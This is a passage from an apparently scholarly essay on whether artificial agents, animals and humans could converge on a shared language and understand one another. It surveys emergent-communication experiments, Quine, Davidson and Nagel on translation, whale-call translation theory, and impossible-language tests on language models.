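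Boldt and Mortensen's best three codes scored higher than the earlier agents' codes in their comparison, and higher than Hindi, but well below Mandarin, French and Arabic. Hindi is an outlier among human languages on this test. Since it is obviously more human-like than any code from a referential game, its poor score raises doubts about what the test measures. The best codes came from richer tasks and vocabularies of around 10,000 symbols, of which the agents used about 1,000. Many earlier experiments had allowed fewer than 100. Even so, symbol frequencies did not follow Zipf's law, and every message was as long as the rules permitted, as if the agents had no reason to be brief.

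Boldt and Mortensen selected settings for how closely the resulting codes resembled human language, so the winning codes' resemblance to it is not evidence of convergence. Their separate search, which sampled settings at random, is more useful. In that search, codes that worked better in the game also tended to be more human-like, with a correlation of magnitude 0.40. Nobody had selected those settings for human-likeness, so the need to communicate may have contributed to it.

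A similar objection applies to the whole field, because designers choose the task, the channel and the pressures, and so may be building in the properties they later discover. Kottur and colleagues got interpretable answers by removing an agent's memory, and a critic could say they simply ruled out the alternatives.

Good controls can partly answer the objection. Wu and Xiao trained agents that received an echo of their own messages, and found that they learned to detect when the echo did not match what they had meant to send. Since the echo was part of the design, Wu and Xiao tested what the agents had added. One control replaced the echo with the same agent's symbol from a different episode, which kept the usual mix of symbols but broke the connection with the current message. Another delivered both agents' symbols in random order, so an agent could not recognise its own by position.

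Such controls separate what agents learn from what designers give them, but they cannot show that the same pressures exist elsewhere. Whether they do depends on the pressure. Sending a signal takes energy everywhere, and many social animals both send and receive signals, but we have no reason to think that other minds forget each question as soon as they answer it, or avoid placing two even-numbered sounds together. The results on brevity and shared conventions are therefore better evidence about unknown minds than those on compositional answers or pronounceable words.

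### Agents' own codes and imposed ones

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) uses codes developed by artificial agents to challenge Fodor's hypothesis that thought takes place in a system of symbols structured like a language. Zhang reasons that if two agents thought this way, they would lose little efficiency by communicating in a symbolic code designed by people instead of their own. A large loss would suggest that their thinking has some other form.

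In Zhang's experiment, two agents started in corners of a grid of five squares by five and had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each saw its own position and the treasure but not its partner. At every step, each agent could send one of four symbols. Some agents learned how to use the symbols themselves. Others had a fixed code, in which the symbol showed the direction of the treasure from the sender. After 500 games of training, repeated ten times for each condition, the agents with their own code took 28.7 steps on average and those with the fixed code took 43.2. The fixed code therefore required 50.5% more steps. (Zhang's conclusion says that the agents with their own code needed 50.5% fewer, but the correct figure is 33.6%.)

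The conclusion about thought does not follow. Both groups communicated with four separate symbols, so the experiment did not compare symbols with anything else. The fixed code was also not much like a language, since it had four labels and no way to combine them. Zhang acknowledges that it is only a simple stand-in. Zhang also trained different agents in the two conditions, so no agent had to translate from its own code into the imposed one.

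The task is a further problem, because the agents did not need to communicate. Each could see the treasure, walk to it and wait. The longest walk from a corner is eight steps, so two agents that went straight there and ignored each other would have easily beaten both groups. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect how badly each had learned the task. At least one other measurement is wrong. Zhang reports an entropy of 2.6 bits per symbol for the agents' own code, but the maximum for four symbols is 2.

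A better experiment would use a task that agents cannot complete without messages, let them develop a code, and then make the same agents switch to a different code. Even if they became much slower, they might just lack practice. People are also slower in a second language, but that does not show that they think without symbols.

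## From similar abilities to mutual understanding

Even if humans and an unknown species can both refer to things and combine signals, each would have to work out the other's code from its behaviour, its surroundings or patterns in the signals. An English speaker can use a dictionary to learn Turkish because some people already speak both languages, but nobody speaks both English and the language of an unknown species.

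### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine described this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets a people whose language has no known relatives and no interpreter. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit". To test the guess, she says "gavagai?" in different situations and notes when people agree. Quine called this radical translation.

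Her tests can rule out many guesses. If people agree when the rabbit is sitting still, "gavagai" does not mean "running". If they disagree when a deer appears, it does not mean "animal". But Quine argued that some alternatives would always remain. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the word could refer to any of these. Pointing does not help, because nobody can point to a rabbit without pointing to part of one. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But the word she takes for "same" might mean "part of the same animal", and then people would say yes even if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part".

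Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate. Two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and there would be no further fact about which was right.

Gareth Evans replied in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that combinations of words narrow the choice of translation. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", people should accept "white gavagai" as a description of a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they refuse, "rabbit" is the better translation. A defender of "rabbit part" can say that the adjective means "part of a white animal", but will have to make similar adjustments throughout the language. The resulting translation manual is more awkward, which is a good reason to reject it for human speakers but a weaker one for aliens, who might not find the same things awkward.

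Quine's conclusion matters less for mutual understanding than it first seems. If two translation manuals fit everything the speakers would ever do, a linguist who uses the wrong one will never find evidence of her mistake. She should worry more about ordinary mistakes she has not yet tested for, such as translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" when it means "small game". Her task is also easier than a whale researcher's, because she can expect the speakers to notice a rabbit and can probably learn to recognise when they agree with her.

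### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas, pointed out that an interpreter has to work out at the same time what a speaker means and what the speaker believes. If someone says what seems to be the word for rain under a clear sky, either the word means something else or the speaker is mistaken. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is right about most obvious things. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

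Davidson thought that interpreters have no alternative to charity, because we can identify a mistake only against a background of agreement. We can disagree with someone who thinks the earth is flat. But if they also deny that the earth is large and solid and that we are standing on it, we lose our reason for thinking they are talking about the earth.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a wholly untranslatable language. When we call some noises a language, we are saying that creatures use them to make claims, some of them true. But he held that we understand truth in a language only through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", which translate its sentences into our own language. If we could translate none of the noises, we would have no grounds for treating them as claims.

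This argument is convincing about evidence but less so about what exists. A researcher who cannot interpret a single whale call has not shown that whales have a language, but a species might have a language that we cannot recognise. Davidson's conclusion also allows for a language of which we could translate only a tenth. Charity can mislead us about other species, since what is obvious to them may be hidden from us. For example, a dog that barks at an apparently empty field may be responding correctly to a scent that we cannot detect.

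### Lions and bats

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein writes, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." This seems to contradict Davidson. If Wittgenstein meant that we could not translate the lion's words, Davidson could ask why we should call the noises talking. But the remark comes just after a passage about visitors to a country with strange traditions, who may master the language and still not understand the people, so Wittgenstein may have meant that we could translate the lion's sentences without seeing their point. Even this claim seems too strong. Lions get thirsty, hunt and protect their cubs, so we could see the point of a lion's remark about water.

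Thomas Nagel's objection is more serious. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he argued that there are facts about how echolocation feels to a bat that humans may be unable to conceive, however much they learn about bats' brains. He replied directly to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an analogy. If nobody had ever developed beyond a mental age of nine, nobody could understand the general theory of relativity, but it would still describe the world. Beings much cleverer than us, he argued, could likewise know and discuss truths that are beyond us.

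Nagel's bat example shows that a mind can lack the concepts to understand some truths, but it is not an example of a wholly untranslatable language. A nine-year-old lacks many of a physicist's concepts, yet the two can talk about lunch. Lacking a sense may also be less of a barrier than the bat example implies, since people blind from birth can distinguish "glow" from "blaze", although they had a shared language to help them. Davidson and Nagel could both be right if we and another species could translate only part of what the other said.

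### Similar drives and experiences

*Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (Bennett, 2021) proposes that two minds must have similar drives and experiences to communicate. In Bennett's account, an organism's body, surroundings and compulsions, such as hunger and pain, define its task. Through experience, it constructs a "solution", which distinguishes better situations from worse ones. To interpret another creature, it assumes that the other has roughly the same solution and looks for a goal that would explain the other's behaviour. For example, a stranger who sees a traveller holding up an empty bottle guesses that the traveller wants water.

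If the two solutions differ, this guess may be wrong. The observer may also fail to notice the signal, because creatures tend to ignore whatever is irrelevant to their own needs. We could therefore see an alien signal and mistake it for meaningless behaviour.

Bennett's requirement seems too strict, because people have worked out what the signals of very different animals mean. The zoologist Karl von Frisch discovered that a honeybee's waggle dance shows other bees where to find food. The angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the sun, and its duration gives the distance. Von Frisch did not live like a bee, but he knew that animals need to find food. Common ground on one subject may be enough to interpret signals about it. The understanding was not mutual, however, since the bees learned nothing about what he meant.

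There is some evidence that agents with different bodies can develop a shared vocabulary. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) reports that two simulated agents with different bodies came to share words for emotions by playing a naming game. However, both agents used the same learning framework, so the result does not show that two different kinds of mind would do the same.

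Bennett's second argument is that a signal compressed as much as possible looks like random noise to anyone without the decoder, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it further. Bennett suggests that this might explain the Fermi paradox, the contrast between the apparently high probability of alien life and our failure to find any. The explanation would apply only to signals not meant for us, since senders who wanted to be noticed could avoid compression. Real compression is also imperfect. *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan, 2016) describes methods that can reveal structure in compressed messages, though finding structure is not enough to work out what a message means.

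Bennett extends the argument to artificial minds. Compact representations tend to generalise better, so he expects a superintelligence to have highly compressed ones. He therefore expects its reasons to be as hard for us to read as a compressed signal. But a compact rule can be easy to understand. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and is much easier to follow than a long table of the planets' positions.

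### Teaching a code through arithmetic

Anyone writing a message to strangers has to teach them its code within the message itself. In 1960, the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, an interstellar language that begins with groups of pulses that stand for numbers, then introduces a few new signals among them.

| Lesson | Example | What the receiver has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | • • • | The pulses come in groups of different sizes |
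| Greater than | • • • • • > • • • | The group before the new signal is always larger |
| Equality | • • • = • • • | The groups on each side are always the same size |
| Addition | • • + • • • = • • • • • | The first two groups together match the third |
| Questions | ?x x + 2 = 5 | Something is missing, and only one number fits |

One example is not enough to show what a symbol means. After receiving five pulses, the signal ">" and three pulses, a receiver might think that ">" means "is different from", or that the whole pattern is a single symbol. Long pauses around ">" help to separate it from the numbers, and further examples, always with the larger number first, make "is different from" unlikely. The receiver can check each guess against arithmetic, which is the same everywhere. If Minsky was right that every intelligent problem-solver discovers arithmetic, these first lessons should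 work for many kinds of mind.

Freudenthal next taught the word for "second" by sending pulses of various lengths, each followed by the word and a number proportional to the pulse's length. This works because a radio pulse has a duration, so the message can include an example of what it describes. A radio message can include examples of numbers and durations, but not of physical objects such as rabbits.

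Agreement on arithmetic stops helping when Lincos describes behaviour. In one of the conversations Freudenthal wrote, a character called Ha asks another, Hb, to find x, where 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha responds "Mal". Hb tries 1/4 and gets "Mal" again, then tries 5/2 and gets "Ben". Freudenthal intended "Ben" to mean "good" and "Mal" to mean "bad". Ha rejects 10/4, although it is correct, because it is not in its simplest form.

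A receiver who knows arithmetic can see that 10/4 is correct and infer that "Mal" does not mean "false". But "Mal" might still mean "too long", "try again" or "that annoys me". To choose between these, the receiver has to work out what Ha wanted, which Bennett's similar drives would make easier. A species whose members never questioned or corrected each other might not even realise that Ha and Hb are individuals.

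Lincos also has to work without replies. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022) notes that two parties with no agreed language can still communicate if the receiver can send something back. A teacher who sees a pupil give the wrong answer can offer a better example. But if the pupil lives 50 light years away, the teacher has to wait a century for each answer.

### Translation without parallel texts

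Computers can learn to translate between English and French without seeing the same text in both languages, because people write about similar things in both. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether this could work for whales, which do not communicate about human topics such as smartphones. All four researchers have links to Project CETI, which studies sperm whales.

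"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines a correct translation as the one that a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give. For a conversation about a whale's sonar, her best translation might be "something about echolocation". Since there is no such mermaid to consult, the paper proposes trying many possible translators and choosing the one whose English is most plausible overall. A language model can be used to estimate plausibility. GPT-3, for example, assigned a calf nursing from its mother over 1,000 times the probability of a calf nursing from its father.

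They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose we know no Welsh but know that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, herring eat tiny crustaceans and sharks eat other sharks. "Bwytaodd" appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". The first sentence repeats "siarc", and only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" probably means "shark". The third sentence then suggests that "eog" means "salmon", and the second that "bennog" means "herring".

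Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this to two networks of concepts linked by relations such as "eats". They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most on the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of concepts in the target language, r is the number in the source language, d is the average number of relations per concept, m is the number of recorded sentences, and α is how far the two languages agree about which relations hold, from 0 to 1. More recordings reduce only the second term. The first falls only if the languages are richer in relations or agree more. Halving the agreement means that we need four times as many relations per concept to keep the first term the same, and four times as many recordings for the second.

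The guarantee is weak for languages of realistic size. Suppose that each language has 1,000 concepts, half of all possible relations hold, and α is 1/2. With the constants included, the formula's limit on the error is then above 100% even with unlimited recordings, so it guarantees nothing. With 100,000 concepts, the limit falls to 24%. Real translators might do much better. In simulations with up to ten concepts, Goldwasser and colleagues found that richer languages were easier to translate. They present the theory as a first step.

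Their second model makes no assumption about grammar. It assumes only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in both languages. Suppose that a bad translator gets 20% of texts wrong, and a tenth of its wrong translations turn out to be nonsense. Each text then has a 2% chance of exposing it, and its chance of surviving 1,000 texts is about two in a billion. But there are many possible translators. If it takes 100 bits to specify one, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and we need about 3,400 texts before we would expect all those as bad as this to have failed. In general, the error that can remain is roughly

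ln(number of possible translators) / (α × number of different texts)

where α is now the share of texts that are nonsense. A simple translator is therefore easier to find than a complicated one, and a species with only a few dozen messages could not supply enough texts.

This calculation treats mistakes as random, but some are systematic and produce sensible English. If a translator always swapped "mother" and "aunt", the error might go undetected for a long time. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that consistent errors eventually produce implausible translations. If a translator turns "reef" into "ocean basin", for instance, its translations will eventually place sea turtles in the deep ocean, where they do not live. This check should work for subjects we know well, but we know much less about what one whale might tell another.

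Whales may also fail to meet the theory's other requirements. Someone must first transcribe the recordings as text, which means deciding which differences between calls matter. The correct translation must also be at least somewhat plausible according to a model trained on human writing. Most importantly, the calls must carry enough varied information to translate. If they don't, a sufficiently flexible translator could still turn them into fluent English.

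### Translating between neural networks

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between the embeddings of different neural networks. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text. The method relies on different networks placing similar texts close together in similar ways.

Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million texts for each network, with no text in both sets. It converts each network's lists into a shared format and from there into the other network's format. Other networks are trained to distinguish the translated lists from real ones, and the translator is trained to make them fail. It is also trained to recover the original list after translating it into the other format and back, and to keep texts close together if they were close before translation.

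The researchers tested the translator by measuring how often the correct list, out of 8,192, was the closest match to the translated one. Across 20 combinations of five networks, the translator succeeded 82–100% of the time. Six combinations were easy because the lists matched at least 99% of the time even without translation. In the other 14, the untranslated lists almost never matched, so the translator's success there is impressive.

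The translation system did much worse on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues had trained it on questions people asked online and answers from Wikipedia. On hospital records, translations from two of the networks, Granite and GTR, found the right match only 1–60% of the time. Even 1% is far better than chance, about one in 8,000, but it would be useless for conversation.

This method requires even more common ground than the theory for whales does. All the networks had learned from human text, and Jha and colleagues assumed they knew what language the hidden documents were in. They also had direct access to the networks' internal lists, whereas whale researchers have recordings of sounds but no comparable record of how whales' brains process them. Whales might also group things quite differently from us. Even vision networks and language models, which both learn from human material, are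 similar mainly in how they group things into broad categories.

### Coordinating without being understood

Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility of two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) propose testing a translator without contact with the animals, by translating each turn of an exchange separately and checking whether the English makes more sense in the original order than shuffled. A translator that invents unrelated sentences should fail this test, but one that always swaps "mother" and "aunt" could still pass.

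Successful cooperation might seem better evidence, but it can also mislead. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied a signalling game between agents in separate rooms. The sender sees whether the state is red or green, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Neither sees what the other sees or does. They share only the signal and the reward, and they take turns in each role. Suppose that opening is right for red and closing is right for green. Two agents could settle on these rules:

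| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sees red | Sends X | Sends Y |
| Sees green | Sends Y | Sends X |
| Receives X | Closes | Opens |
| Receives Y | Opens | Closes |

They succeed every time. When A sees red, it sends X and B opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends Y and A opens the switch. But A would have closed the switch on receiving X. If A assumes that B reads signals the same way, A will conclude that closing is right for red and will choose wrongly if it ever has to deal with red alone.

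Kondylidis and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with two agents. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs were earning the full reward, but in about 40% of runs the receiver almost never did what the sender would have done. In a sense, each of these agents had learned to speak one code and understand another, as a Dane and a Swede might. This stopped working as well when a third agent joined, and the average reward was still only 80% of the maximum after another 10,000 rounds.

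Three agents that all interacted from the start almost always avoided the problem, and they could later include a fourth. This is because C has only one rule for reading X, so A and B must use X for the same state if they both have to communicate with C. When two of the three could not interact with each other, misunderstandings were again common. A linguist who practises with only one speaker could have the same problem, and talking to several people who also talk to one another would help reveal it.

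### A humpback whale called Twain

*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange with a wild humpback whale. In August 2021, the researchers played a "whup", a call humpbacks probably use to keep in contact, through an underwater speaker in Southeast Alaska. They had recorded the call the day before from a group that included a female known as Twain. Over 20 minutes, they played it 38 times, and Twain, who stayed within about 100 metres of the boat, called 36 times.

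After the first three broadcasts, the team timed each later one to respond to Twain's calls. Observers who did not know what the team was playing divided her behaviour into phases of engagement, agitation and departure. The delay before her call was much more likely to match the delay before the previous broadcast during engagement than during agitation. McCowan and colleagues conclude that she was deliberately taking part in an exchange.

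That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one encounter with one whale. The team adjusted its timing to hers, so it may have caused some of the matching itself. Trials on other days, which used older recordings, led to no interaction. McCowan and colleagues think Twain may have responded because she recognised the caller, or even because the call was her own.

Taking turns also requires little understanding. Someone who knows one word of Turkish can repeat it to a stranger for several minutes and get a reply each time. The team could change only the timing of its one call, and McCowan and colleagues suggest that this limit may have frustrated or bored Twain. They did not claim to know what she meant, and the exchange does not show what she took the broadcasts to mean.

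### Better evidence of understanding

Success at one task is weak evidence of mutual understanding because many different interpretations can lead to the same success. *Successful Misunderstandings* shows this for a case with two states and two actions, and Twain's replies fit almost any meaning that would lead a whale to answer. Good evidence must come from situations where rival interpretations predict different behaviour. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), which translates between human language and messages that artificial agents develop, accordingly tests whether a translation lets people correctly infer what an agent believes and whether people and agents can work together through it.

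Suppose researchers think one whale call means "fish" and another means "below". They could first predict what whales will do after hearing each call, then compare the whales' actual responses with their responses to unfamiliar calls that are equally loud and long. Next, they could play the two calls in a combination that no whale in the group has heard before. If the whales dive for fish the first time, and other groups that use the same calls do too, "fish below" becomes a much more likely translation. If a whale found no fish and then called differently or ignored the next broadcast, that would be further evidence that it had taken the message as a claim about fish.

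Mutual understanding also requires the researchers to understand the whales. They would have to hear a new combination from a whale, work out from it where the fish were, and find them there.

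## AI systems that learned language from people

A language model learns language from text that people wrote, as a parrot learns "hello" from people, so its fluency is not an example of convergence. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's settings to make the actual next token more probable. Training repeats these steps over a vast amount of text.

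A language model and its training are very unlike a human brain and a childhood. The model's fluency shows that a system with a different physical basis and way of learning can acquire a language, but not that it would develop one if there were none to copy.

### Learning from a copy

The linguist Philip Resnik compares language models to aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written. He sees no reason why the processes in the aliens' brains should correspond to those in ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that they expect some correspondence, and that the aliens would be worth studying even without it. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation. A dolphin scientist who studied sharks would learn which parts of the dolphins' method are necessary for hunting. Similarly, if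 two very different mechanisms can support language, then language depends less on the details of the human brain than we might have thought.

Watumull and Chomsky expect any genuine AI to place thoughts inside thoughts, as human language does, but they describe machine learning as a brute-force method of associating patterns that does not resemble human cognition. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can learn from strings of words without being limited to representing strings. Children learn language from a continuous stream of sound, and nobody concludes from this that they can represent only sound.

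Experiments on forming questions support this answer. English speakers use the grouping of words to decide which "is" to move when they turn "The man who is tired is leaving" into a question. According to Futrell and Mahowald, McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to convert statements into questions learned a rule based on word order instead. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on grouping. The sentences came from a human kind of grammar, so the networks did not invent grouping, but they learned it when a simpler rule was available, without anyone specifying which rule to prefer.

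### Impossible languages

Chomsky's best-known objection to language models is that they can learn too much. With Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023) that children can acquire only certain kinds of grammar, whereas language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks the principles that all human languages supposedly obey. An example is a language that marks a verb as plural by adding a particle exactly four words later. If a network learned this as easily as English, its success with English would do little to explain why human languages have the structure they do.

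Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, were the first to test the objection thoroughly. They altered a collection of English text in three main ways:

- **Shuffling:** They rearranged the tokens of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as one reordering for all sentences of ten tokens and another for all sentences of eleven.
- **Reversing:** They put a marker at a random place in each sentence and reversed either everything after it or the whole sentence.
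- **Hopping:** They removed the endings of present-tense verbs and put a marker for singular or plural four words or four tokens after the verb.

The researchers trained new copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on each version. They measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

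perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of √16, or 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than it learned the impossible versions. Random shuffling led to the highest perplexity, followed by shuffling according to sentence length. Kallini and colleagues concluded that Chomsky's claim was wrong, at least for this model.

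The random shuffles are poor evidence for that conclusion, because even a perfect learner would find them harder to predict. Ten different words can be arranged in millions of orders, and English allows very few of them. The fixed shuffles are a fairer test because each English sentence corresponds to exactly one shuffled sentence of the same length, so a perfect learner would have the same perplexity on both. GPT-2's higher perplexity on the fixed shuffles therefore reflects a limit of GPT-2. One likely reason is that words that help predict each other are usually close together in English, and shuffling separates them.

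### What later tests found

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 12 languages in *Anything Goes?*, using translations of the same sentences. The English version had about ten million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. GPT-2 learned 11 of the languages better than any of their shuffled versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping every pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the unshuffled text, though the difference was not significant.

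However, perplexity did not cleanly separate real languages from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. This matters less than it may seem, because a child does not choose between Russian and scrambled English, but it means we cannot tell from perplexity alone whether humans could learn an unfamiliar language.

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a more negative result. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower average perplexity in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They concluded that GPT-2 lacks the biases that shape human languages.

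The type of alteration made a large difference. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages. But the real language was easier to learn than its complete reversal in only two of the nine, and easier than a version with the first and third words swapped in only two. Complete reversal keeps the words of each phrase together, and swapping the first and third words leaves most of a long sentence unchanged. In the other 36 comparisons, the real language was easier to learn 24 times. Leaving out the least favourable cases after seeing the results is not a fair test of Chomsky's claim, but it suggests that alterations are harder for GPT-2 to learn when they break up phrases. Ziv and colleagues also used different training settings from the earlier studies and acknowledge that these could have changed the results.

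Other follow-ups have not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that GPT-2 small learned natural language much better than a reversed version, but used only one training run per condition, so chance could have affected the comparison. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all its models learned natural language more easily than text shuffled by sentence length.

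Larger models do better on impossible languages. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the altered English. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered English than on the matching version of ordinary English. Model size is the number of adjustable settings.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
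|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Shuffle fixed by length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Reversal after a marker | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to size, arguing that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But the Llama and Qwen models had already learned from huge amounts of ordinary text, so they could treat the altered English as a cipher for a language they knew, as English-speaking children do with Pig Latin. Size also does not explain why the smallest Qwen model had smaller gaps than a Llama model six times as large. Among the Qwen models, the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model. A fair test of size would involve training large models on impossible languages from the beginning.

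Researchers also disagree about what it would mean if a model learned these languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that if a model easily learns even some of them, it is not an adequate model of how people learn. Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote *Mission*, reply that humans might fail the same test. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people use different brain regions for possible and impossible languages, so the participants may have learned the impossible rules as a puzzle rather than as a language.

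*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes comparing pairs of languages to find out which biases help a learner. This is a better use of the method than trying to prove Chomsky right or wrong with one score. So far, the evidence suggests that networks learn a language more easily when related words are close together, and the same might be true of other minds with limited memory. In the tests by Kallini and colleagues, GPT-2 also had more difficulty with rules based on counting, but such a rule made little difference to the Qwen models, which had already been trained on ordinary text. The evidence is weaker because these models are all Transformers, a type of network that engineers first designed to translate human languages.

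The results are awkward for Chomsky. If the principles of language follow from laws that apply to every computing system, as he and Watumull now argue, we might expect artificial networks to have trouble with languages that break those principles. He can reply that these networks are not genuine intelligences. But if an intelligence must have the human kind of grammar to be genuine, no machine could count as evidence against him.

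### An octopus on a telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language, such as written words, cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes its argument through a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps into the cable. O has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

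O handles small talk well because A and B have had many similar conversations. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the device, but it can reply with something like "Great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. O does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that O never understood the messages and that A supplied the meaning by interpreting O's replies as if they came from B.

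Besides a claim about meaning, the story contains a prediction that a system trained on form will fail when it meets something new. This prediction has not held up well for language models, which can give sensible advice about bears and suggest improvements to a catapult. They have an advantage over O, because people have written a great deal about bears, ropes and sticks, while O had only the messages of two people. A defender of the argument can say that the models are reusing what others wrote, but people also get most of their knowledge of bears from others, and they can understand advice about bears without having met one.

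The claim about meaning is harder to test. O, the octopus, might also have more useful knowledge than Bender and Koller allow. It knows that fish swim and that some animals eat others, so it could look for words that fit these relations, much as Goldwasser and colleagues propose doing with whale calls. This would not tell O what a coconut looks like, but it might help O start working out what some words mean. A model trained only on text could not do the same, because it has no separate experience of the sea.

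### Three replies to the octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Someone who understands "aunt" knows how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "niece", and does not need to have met any particular aunt. On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to decide whether it grasps a concept, because we cannot tell from its training data.

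This reply works well for "aunt" and for words such as "unicorn" that refer to nothing. It is weaker for "red", since a system might know how all the colour words relate without knowing which colour any of them names. People blind from birth also know a lot about these relations, and it would be odd to say that they do not understand colour words at all. Piantadosi and Hill therefore give good reason to think that a model can have part of a word's meaning, though perhaps not all of it.

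In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words may refer to things in the world because the text it learned from is connected to those things through the people who wrote it. They draw on a philosophical tradition in which a word's reference depends partly on its history and on other speakers. Hilary Putnam, for example, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could identify them.

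If this argument is right, O's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though O would not recognise one. Referring to something requires much less than understanding it, as Putnam showed by pointing out that he could refer to elms without being able to tell them from beeches. Reference may also require the model to belong to our linguistic community, which producing similar text does not guarantee. The argument also makes models less useful as evidence about separate minds, because an alien that had never read our writing could not rely on our use of "elm" to refer to elms.

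In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the strongest claim for language models. They argue that sophisticated models have understanding, beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. They start with ordinary descriptions of what the models do and infer mental states from them. For example, answering a question correctly suggests knowing the answer, and knowing something implies believing it. They reject the argument that a model cannot understand because it is "just" a program that predicts words, since we can't tell from a description of the mechanism which mental states it can support.

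Critics of Cappelen and Dever can object to the first step. A calculator gives the answer to 7 times 8, but few people would say that it knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a language model does much more, such as explaining and correcting its answers. That makes it more reasonable to say that the model knows things, but saying so may still mislead us if the model's abilities fit together differently from ours.

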